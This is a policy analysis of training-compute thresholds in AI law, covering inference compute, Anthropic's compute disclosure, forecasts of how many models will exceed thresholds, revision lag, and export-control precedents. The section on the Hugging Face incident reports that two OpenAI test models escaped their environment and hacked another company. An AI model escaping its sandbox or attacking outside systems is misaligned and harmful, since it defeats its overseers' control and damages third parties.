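Counting the teacher model's compute toward the student model's total would fix this problem but create a worse one. Text written by large models is widespread on the internet, so a law that counted the teacher's full compute could cover a student project that used a few thousand pages of it. New York's legislators tried a provision on distilled models but dropped it within months.

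A developer can also use distillation within a single training programme. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network suggested promising moves for a given position. A search procedure then called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and found better moves than the network had first suggested. After 25,000 games played this way, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network made the search better, and the cycle repeated. In each round, the network learned to do immediately what had previously required a long search.

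Ord is unsure what a similar method would do to language models, and the possibilities he describes have different implications for a compute threshold. Repeated rounds could produce very rapid gains. Or the method could just supply the high-quality text that developers are running out of, in which case pretraining runs would start growing again and more models would exceed the threshold.

### Inference compute

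Inference compute is the computation a model uses after training to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer or user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. In 2024, OpenAI showed that its first reasoning model, o1, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute used on each problem.

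Ord argues that this "threatens to break" the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research had found that using ten times as much inference compute often helps as much as using about three to ten times as much pretraining compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

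Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more inference compute than usual. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. Replacing 0.7 with the ends of the range gives 10^26 and 10^28. In every case, a model trained with a tenth of the European threshold performs at least as well as one trained at the American threshold. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, released in early 2025, might already do better than a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP.

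Ord acknowledges that this has a limit, because many techniques reach a plateau where more inference compute brings no improvement. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it. Raising the plateau takes research, though developers were making quick progress when Ord wrote. OpenAI had shown o3's score still rising at 10,000 times the compute used by o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

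The benefit of inference compute also varies by task. It is largest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and parts of mathematics, and where a person would need a long time to solve the problem. A model can try to break into a computer system thousands of times and see whether each attempt works, but it can't find out whether a recipe for a pathogen works by thinking for longer. Inference compute therefore probably undermines the thresholds more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

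Heavy use of inference makes misuse harder in one way, because whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra compute on every task. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a dangerous level, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Someone who stole the weights would still face most of the cost of using them. A criminal with a small budget therefore gains less from such a model than from one whose developer paid for the same ability during training.

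Legislators can't repair the thresholds by adding inference compute to the total. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its inference compute depends on who uses it and for what, so the same model would be over the threshold in some uses and under it in others. As a compromise, Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above perhaps 10^24 FLOP whose developers trained them to make good use of heavy inference. He admits that this would be more complicated and make the threshold less clear.

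No government has yet set a trigger based on inference compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's non-binding arrangements for frontier AI, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but their definitions also count only the compute used for training and later changes to the model. Ansari's wording is slightly too broad, since some providers in the EU must report serious incidents involving models in use. Still, no amount of inference compute brings a model under any of these laws.

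Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, 15 of which rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. These methods work when the company running the model cooperates, but Ansari rates none of them adequate against a capable state that does not.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading developers keep their training compute secret, so most of the evidence so far consists of estimates and extrapolations. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026; 财联社, *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*, 2026). He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that many recent gains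 came from better algorithms.

The growth trend that fit GPT-4 well in hindsight would have failed badly for 2026. Starting from GPT-4's 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and growing fourfold a year, it puts the expected frontier at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. Some of the models that advanced the frontier that year used less than a twentieth of that. A legislature that had set its threshold by this forecast in 2023 would have missed more of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 than one that copied 10^26 from the executive order.

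In a message that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be "much bigger". Even so, a model three times bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still be under 10^26 FLOP.

Some of the models McCandlish describes advanced the frontier while they were under the threshold, and in those cases the law gave no advance warning. This contradicts a common defence of compute thresholds, which holds that efficiency gains don't matter much because the leading companies use them too. Those companies combine the better methods with the largest training runs, so any new and dangerous capability should appear first in a model far above the threshold, where the regulator sees it and has time to prepare before smaller models catch up. If the first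 such model takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, and g is 2.83, others need about a year to match it with less than 10^26.

He left out details that determine how much that matters. He gave no total for any model, and he did not say which models advanced the frontier or in what respect. A model can advance it by being the best at everything, at one task, or for its price. "Most" models could also include several small, cheap ones that nobody expected to come near 10^26.

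Nesov, in the thread started by backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's most capable line, sold as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, being above 10^26. He thinks the models below that level are likely Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If he is right, the defence holds only for the most capable models, not the next tier down.

The accounting is also unclear. backslashN reports a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Without that clarification, readers could infer little about the legal total from the statement. If Anthropic trained some of these models on the outputs of larger ones, as Nesov suspects of Opus 4.8, the figure may omit the larger models' compute. It is unclear, too, how the company counted operations in lower-precision number formats, which chips perform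 faster. Nesov earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and he now thinks that could be about four times too high. Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 also depends on outside estimates, so some of its entries may be overestimates.

The legal effect is smaller than it may seem, at least for Anthropic. SB 53 covers a developer that has even one model above 10^26, so if Mythos and Fable are above that, the law covers Anthropic however much compute its other models used. The models below the threshold are still exempt from duties that apply model by model, such as the transparency report at release. The law would not apply at all to a rival with equally good methods but no model above 10^26.

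The statement also advertises Anthropic's engineers, so the company's motives deserve some thought. But it supports a change that would burden Anthropic. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, though he still regards compute as an important input.

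A lower threshold would also go out of date. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods Anthropic has gained since would cut this to about 10^26. If g stays at 3, a developer could match Fable 5.0 with less than 10^25 FLOP about two years later.

### The Hugging Face incident

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No disclosure rule in California applied, and OpenAI revealed the incident voluntarily. According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed reliance on the current 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident outside the law.

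State officials gave a different reason, saying that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). They appear to mean the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which depends on what a model did and what harm followed, not on the number of operations used to train it. OpenAI's request to the state supports this reading. The company wants the law to reach models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of similar escapes as a reason for new safety standards.

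The incident is therefore weak evidence that efficiency gains have made the threshold ineffective. It would be good evidence if OpenAI had trained the two models with less than 10^26 operations, but the state's explanation holds whatever the total was. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more models under SB 53. If one of them carried out the same kind of hack, however, its developer would still not have to report it unless the Legislature also changed the definition of an incident.

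## Why a fixed threshold catches more models each year

Cheaper chips and bigger budgets push more models over thresholds that lawmakers set for a few leading developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run cost about $7 million. If a dollar buys a third more computation each year, the same run will cost about $3 million in 2027 and $1.7 million in 2029, which a medium-sized software company could afford. Budgets are growing even faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that spending on hardware for the largest training run has roughly tripled every year.

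A threshold is over-inclusive when it covers models that lawmakers did not mean to cover. Critics of the present thresholds expect them to cover dozens or hundreds of such models before the end of the decade.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts with all the computation the world spends on AI and works down to individual models. It assumes that this total grows about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4, from another forecaster's study of chip supply and data centres, and 6.3, the historical growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. The lower figure gets three times the weight, a choice Kumar and Manning call subjective. (They also mention growth of four to five times a year, but that is the trend in compute per model.)

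The forecast assigns 40% of total compute to training released models, and 30% from 2027 onward. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and about 9% into models between a hundredth and a tenth its size.

As a simplified example, suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and the largest model takes a fifth of that, 2 × 10^26. Models in the top band, from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, use 9 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If they average 6 × 10^25, there are 15 of them, all above the European threshold of 10^25. The band below also has about 15 models, but only about five are above the threshold. The next year, developers train the same number of models, each with four times as much compute. The lower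 band now runs from 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^25, so about 13 of its 15 models are above the threshold. The law catches about 28 new models that year, up from about 20.

Kumar and Manning ran their model 1,000 times, varying the growth rates and other inputs. The table gives the median number of AI models released by the end of each year, with the range that contains 90% of the results in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
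|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

More new models pass a fixed threshold each year. In the median case, 22 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 do in 2028. A threshold that moved with the largest model would catch about 15 new models every year.

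Kumar and Manning checked their model by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years tested.

Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run, then estimates how many models will come close to it. If past trends continue, about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. ("Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state of the art or historically important.) If investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, the figures are about 10 and 61. In a boom, where one computing cluster costs a trillion dollars, they are about 80 and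 528.

The two forecasts roughly agree for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and 30. But both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they share its gaps. The database misses more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because fewer of the models just above the threshold are notable enough to include. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but counted only 156 of them as notable.

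The number of models with legal duties will differ from both forecasts. Some models are available only in China, for example, and the EU may not count video generators as general-purpose models. On the other hand, a regulator might count DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as two models, while Epoch AI counts them as one because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3.

### The counts so far

Epoch AI has counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and lists another 22 that it believes are below that but cannot rule out. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26) have estimates above 10^26. As of November 2026, the list included no models released after the middle of 2025, so 33 is a minimum.

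The 33 models come from 12 developers, which is probably why some sources give 12 as the number of models over the European threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other 14 include a model from Saudi Aramco, an oil company, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the figure for GPT-4.

Many of these numbers are rough because Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's test scores when the developer publishes too little to calculate it. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a model estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, such as Claude 3 Opus, could actually be below the threshold.

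The 2025 counts are the first fair test of the Kumar and Manning forecast. By the middle of that year, 33 models were already above 10^25 FLOP, just inside the range of 32 to 64 forecast for December. Two models were above 10^26, fewer than the three to 11 forecast for December, but half the year remained. No comparable public count exists for 2026. Anthropic disclosed that most of its Claude models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the total above that threshold is near or below the bottom of the forecast range, although other developers may have relied more on size.

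Better training methods slow the rise in the count, because a developer that can get the same result from a smaller run may stop before reaching the threshold. Both forecasts assume that developers will keep using more compute for their largest models. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP will almost certainly keep growing, but the figures for 2028 and 2030 depend heavily on how developers divide their money between larger training runs and other ways of improving a model.

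### What over-inclusion costs

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers who have to write risk frameworks, pay auditors and file reports for models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. The center also argues that a regime meant for exceptional models loses focus when it covers hundreds of ordinary ones.

Fixed costs burden the smallest developers most. If complying with a law costs $1 million per model, whatever the model's size, it adds about 14% to the cost of a $7 million training run but only 0.14% to the cost of a $700 million one. A company just above the threshold might respond by training a slightly smaller model or building on someone else's.

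Regulators would also have more models to review. Four models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. The median forecast for 2028 is 48, or nearly one a week, and the top of the forecast range is about two a week. An office with 20 reviewers could have spent five years of staff time on each of the four models in 2023. With 48 models, it would have five months for each, and reviewers might spend time on a harmless model that they needed for a dangerous one.

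Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models entirely. A regulator can also save work by dealing with companies instead of individual models. If the same three companies release more than half of the models above the threshold, as on Epoch AI's list, reviewers can read each company's safety framework once and check only what is different about each new model.

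The same number of unnecessary cases would do more harm in the EU than in California, because the EU's duties are much heavier than the reporting California requires of small companies.

### Sacks's objection

On October 17, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic that classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he said that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes'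 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

People usually reply that a law can add a second condition on the size of the developer. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (June 2026) proposed covering only developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had similarly praised the bill's exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies.

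Under the framework's test, a start-up with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $40 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending would have no duties. Most of Silicon Valley would also have none, because few companies earn or spend that much on AI. The leaked bill is a separate document. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the size condition, Sacks is wrong about small companies.

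He is still partly right to say "eventually." A company that earns $60 million a year from AI and doubles its sales annually will pass $500 million in a little over three years. By then it is no longer small, but its models may be far from the frontier. Once such companies are common, the second condition will exclude fewer of the developers that the compute threshold catches by mistake.

SB 53 counts a developer's total revenue, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and kept its revenue test, an oil company with one model trained with half as much compute as GPT-4 could count as a large frontier developer. Under the framework, the company would probably be exempt unless it also spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

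The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes SB 53's scope as clear and narrow for now, because the law combines compute and revenue tests. Sacks's complaint fits European law better than American law, because the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has no condition on company size.

### Which way to move the threshold

The Reason Foundation also points out that a fixed threshold can miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones that are no more capable. A legislature that wants to correct the threshold then has to decide whether to lower or raise it.

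One example is a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in 2023 and left unchanged until 2026. With the eight-month halving time, each operation in 2026 achieves as much as 22.6 did in 2023. The example assumes that the largest models use 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 (the estimate for Gemini Ultra) and 10^27 FLOP in 2026 (Sacks's figure).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute that a model at the threshold would have needed with 2023 methods | 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
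| Largest model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Largest model compared with the threshold | 5 times | 100 times |

A model right at the threshold in 2026 is more capable than the largest model of 2023, but it is much further behind the largest model of its own year. It has a hundredth of that model's compute, whereas a model at the threshold in 2023 had a fifth of the compute of the largest.

If the legislature wants to cover every model that reaches a fixed level of danger, and it believes models reached that level at 10^25 with the methods of 2023, it should lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23. If it wants to cover only the few leading models, it should keep the threshold at a fifth of the largest model's training compute, which means raising it to 2 × 10^26. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 450.

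The direction of the corrections is more certain than their size. Sacks's figure may be too high, since Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. With Nesov's guess, the threshold for the leading few would still rise, to 6 × 10^25. If efficiency improved at the slowest rate in the range Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold for a fixed level of danger would still fall, to 1.7 × 10^24.

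A legislature concerned with danger might still have good reason to raise its threshold once, if it finds that it first set it too low. Heim and Koessler say that regulators should raise a threshold when models above it turn out to pose limited risks. Suppose experience shows that serious danger begins at a capability that would have taken 10^27 FLOP in 2023. With the methods of 2026, that capability takes about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the legislature should raise its threshold from 10^25 to that figure. The threshold would then have to fall as methods improved further. It could stay higher if society became better at withstanding attacks and accidents, which Heim and Koessler also count as a reason to adjust it.

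Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains give reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Lowering it makes sense because developers can train more capable models with less compute. But better algorithms and cheaper computation also bring more developers with modest resources above a given threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive, and so favors raising it. Cheaper computation does this directly by reducing the price of 10^25 operations. Better algorithms make the resulting model more useful without changing that price, so more companies may find such a run worth paying for, although others will settle for a smaller run.

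Lowering the threshold to follow a fixed level of danger would soon make it impractical. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $300,000, which many university groups and small firms could afford. The law would cover hundreds of models, most of them probably harmless, and the compute threshold would no longer spare small developers.

Epoch AI concludes that a law based on training compute must either accommodate a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Raising the threshold makes sense mainly if it is meant to target the leading models, as the European Commission says its own threshold is.

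Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because they have different aims. Sacks asks whether 10^25 is "still the frontier", which is the right question for a law about leading companies. Anthropic is more concerned with danger, and warns in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. The framework's size condition, however, would exempt a small company that trained such a model.

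## Why revising a number in law takes years

A legislature that knows which way to move its threshold still has to get the new number into force. Revision lag is the time between the evidence behind a legal number and the date a corrected number applies. It is a sum of stages:

revision lag = observing + drafting + negotiating + enacting + applying + enforcing + reviewing

Officials have to notice what developers are building and estimate its size. They then draft legal wording based on that estimate, negotiate it with people who disagree, and take the result through formal votes. Companies usually get time to prepare before the law's duties apply, and the regulator may have to wait even longer before it can fine anyone. Review tends to come last, and if the number turns out to be wrong, correcting it means repeating most of these stages.

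### From GPT-4 to enforcement in the EU

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has been through every stage except a completed review.

| Stage | What happened | Date | Months since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | OpenAI released GPT-4, the main model behind the number | March 2023 | |
| Draft and negotiate | Negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act | December 2023 | 9 |
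| Enact | The Act entered into force | August 2024 | 8 |
| Apply | Duties began for models above the threshold | August 2025 | 12 |
| Enforce | The Commission could start enforcing those duties | August 2026 | 12 |
| Review | The number was still 10^25 in October 2026 | Open | |

Enforcement came 41 months after the evidence and 32 months after negotiators settled on the number. The last two years were a deliberate delay, because companies needed time to learn what the law required and the Commission needed time to write guidance and hire staff. In April 2026, Bertuzzi pointed out that the threshold about to become enforceable reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier.

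The frontier moved a long way in those 32 months. The largest known training run went from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Gemini Ultra, to somewhere between Nesov's 3 × 10^26 and Sacks's 10^27, which is growth of 6 to 20 times. At the eight-month halving time, better training methods brought a further 16-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute, meaning the compute a model would have needed with the methods of December 2023:

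6 × 16 ≈ 100, and 20 × 16 = 320

At the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, the result is about 30 to 100. A 100-fold gain is larger than the jump in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. These figures are rough, because both compute totals are outside estimates and capability does not rise in proportion to effective compute.

Given the eight-month halving time, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would have to halve every eight months to stay accurate. Even a number that was exactly right at first would therefore be eight times too high after the two one-year waits before application and enforcement.

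The EU can move faster when it faces a deadline. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, became law on July 8, 2026, and entered into force on July 27, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. Lawmakers had a deadline because the duties on high-risk AI systems, which the amendments postponed, would otherwise have begun on August 2. An out-of-date compute threshold creates no such deadline, because it causes no immediate, visible problem when it stops fitting the technology.

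### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that the right moment to act is hard to find, however quickly regulators can move. In the central passage, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that while a technology is young and people could still change its course, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify interfering. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

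A number in law can become hard to change once people rely on it. In early 2023, lawmakers could easily have written almost any figure into a draft, because no company had arranged its business around one, but they knew very little about which figure to choose. By late 2026 they knew much more, but three American states had 10^26 in their statutes, a bill in Congress used the same number, and developers had built compliance programmes around it.

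Collingridge still thought technology could be controlled. He recommended making decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake, and keeping several technical options open so that societies never depend on just one. According to Genus and Stirling, knowledge of similar past decisions can also help prevent big mistakes before anyone has practical experience of the new technology.

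By this standard, a compute threshold is a fairly good choice, since correcting it means changing one figure, while undoing a ban on a particular design might mean rebuilding an industry. But the figure is easy to correct only if someone has the authority to change it without reopening the whole law. The Commission has more of that authority than California's reviewers do.

### The pacing problem

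*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) popularised a different diagnosis, called the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses it together with Collingridge's dilemma, but the two problems need different remedies. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what a new technology will do.

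In his own chapter of the book, Marchant divides the pacing problem into two parts. One is that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change. His example is the US Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, in which Congress set a scale of increasingly strict requirements for areas with too much ozone. Congress based the scale on the existing ozone standard, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the way of measuring it. The scale no longer made sense, and resolving the problem took extensive litigation.

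Revision also takes years because legal institutions have become slower. Legislatures take up an issue when a crisis makes it urgent, and may then leave it alone for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court, which discourages them from updating old ones. The Delaney Clause of 1958, for instance, banned food additives containing anything found to cause cancer in people or animals, which amounted to a threshold of zero. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could do that, and Congress didn't do so until 1996.

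These stories illustrate the problem but do not measure it. Marchant lists many growth rates for technology, including transistors per chip, DNA sequencing and patent filings. For the law, he offers only examples that he calls anecdotal and quotations from experts who believe it is behind. He also concedes that delay can be useful, since a rule written too early may lock in an inferior technology.

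Frequent revision causes its own problems. California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission cars came with a review every two years. According to Marchant, the reviews let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build but also produced instability and "strategic behavior". A company that expects a number to change has a reason to spend money trying to influence the change.

### Whether only precise numbers go out of date

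Many lawyers doubt that the law as a whole has trouble keeping up with technology. Bennett Moses (2003) observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Most inventions require no change in the law. Problems arise when a precise rule was a good proxy for its purpose only under the conditions its drafter knew. For example, a restaurant owner who wants to protect customers from nuisance might ban dogs. If breeders then produce a perfectly behaved dog, the ban covers an animal the owner would have exempted.

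Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses this to argue against most technology-specific legislation. He distinguishes rules, such as a posted speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Following the legal economist Louis Kaplow, he explains that rules take more work to write, because someone has to decide their content in advance, while standards take more work to apply, because a court or an adviser has to work out what they mean in each case. When facts change quickly, the effort needed to write a rule slows its revision. A standard such as negligence, which asks whether someone took reasonable care, can adjust without a legislative vote. On this view, lawmakers could avoid revision lag by not using numbers like 10^26.

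The lag seems worst for specific numbers. In SB 53, the "10^26" threshold ages much faster than the ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But general wording also needs revision, which judges provide. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex took effect. Telephone calls and letters had different rules, and a telex was instantaneous like a call but written like a letter. The court chose the telephone rule. Until then, Bennett Moses says, any honest lawyer would have told a client that the law was unclear.

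Dickinson's main case study also fits his argument less well than he suggests. In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to punish hackers, using the general phrase "exceeds authorized access". Congress extended the law in 1996 to practically any computer connected to the internet. As computers spread through workplaces, the phrase could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work. Lower courts disagreed about it for years before the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, by six votes to three. That was 35 years after the original wording, even though the provision had no number to recalculate. Defenders of the common law can fairly reply that this was a statute rather than a doctrine judges had built case by case, but the courts that interpreted it are the institution Dickinson wants to rely on.

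In a later article, Bennett Moses reached a similar conclusion about technology-neutral drafting, the practice of writing statutes without mentioning particular technologies. She argued that it may treat existing technologies fairly but does not keep a statute working as technology changes. It matters more which institutions can adapt the law afterwards.

For AI, the objection also conflicts with legislators' reason for wanting a number, which is that developers have to know in advance whether the duties apply to them. Omitting the number avoids the need to revise it, but leaves developers uncertain and postpones the decision about whether they are covered.

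### US export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American system of export licences for fast computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, the concern was that commercial machines could also simulate nuclear weapon tests, help produce chemical and biological weapons, and support military command. Officials rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An Intel 386, a personal-computer chip from the 1980s, rated about 6. MTOPS measured speed, whereas FLOP in AI law measures total computation.

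In January 1996 the government raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included Russia and China. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an exporter could sell a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country without a licence, but needed one from 2,000 MTOPS upward if the buyer raised military or weapons concerns.

The government made this change without much evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that officials had not identified how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes. The Department of Energy finished a study of the machines' use in nuclear weapons development only in June 1998, more than two years after the new limits took effect. The government had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that nobody could control such computers any longer because they were available worldwide.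 GAO judged that the study lacked the evidence for this conclusion.

Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that exporters proposed 938 such sales to civilian buyers between February 1998 and March 1999, most of which did not need a licence. The act also required the president to justify any change to the tier 3 limit in a report to Congress, and then to wait before making the change. By 2006 the wait was 60 days.

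According to GAO, the executive branch announced plans for another increase in July 1999, three and a half years after the 1996 change. That November, GAO found that the president's report had not fully met the act's requirements. The government planned a further increase for early 2002, arguing that systems with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers and that foreign buyers could link many small computers into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer. According to IT World Canada, GAO concluded that the increases "were not adequately justified" and relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations.

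By then the unit itself, MTOPS, had become a poor measure of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that ordinary chips had gained the ability to do many short, simple calculations for sound and video. The MTOPS formula counted these, and so overstated the scientific power of cheap machines by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one operation to long lists of numbers at once and that mattered most for national security. A cluster of off-the-shelf parts could therefore get the same rating as a machine built to order for weapons research. Raising the limit would not have fixed this, because any limit high enough to exempt the clusters would also have exempted some of the specialised machines.

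The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second, and weights them by the type of machine:

adjusted performance = weight × peak speed

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the new limit was 0.75. A vector machine with a peak speed of 1 trillion calculations per second scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while a cluster of ordinary processors with twice that speed scored 0.6 and did not.

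People had been suggesting alternatives to the old formula since 1999. The Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the problem in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, and the group agreed to it that December. The president reported to Congress on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. Eight days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected four errors in the rule. *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007) fixed more mistakes, more than a year after the rule took effect.

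The mandatory wait before Congress took up only 60 days of a process that had lasted about seven years since the first suggestions and about two since the official assessment. Most of the time went on deciding what to measure and getting other countries to accept it. Giving an AI regulator a quick way to change the 10^26 training-compute threshold would therefore solve only the easier half of the problem, since a new value will not help if training compute stops being a useful measure.

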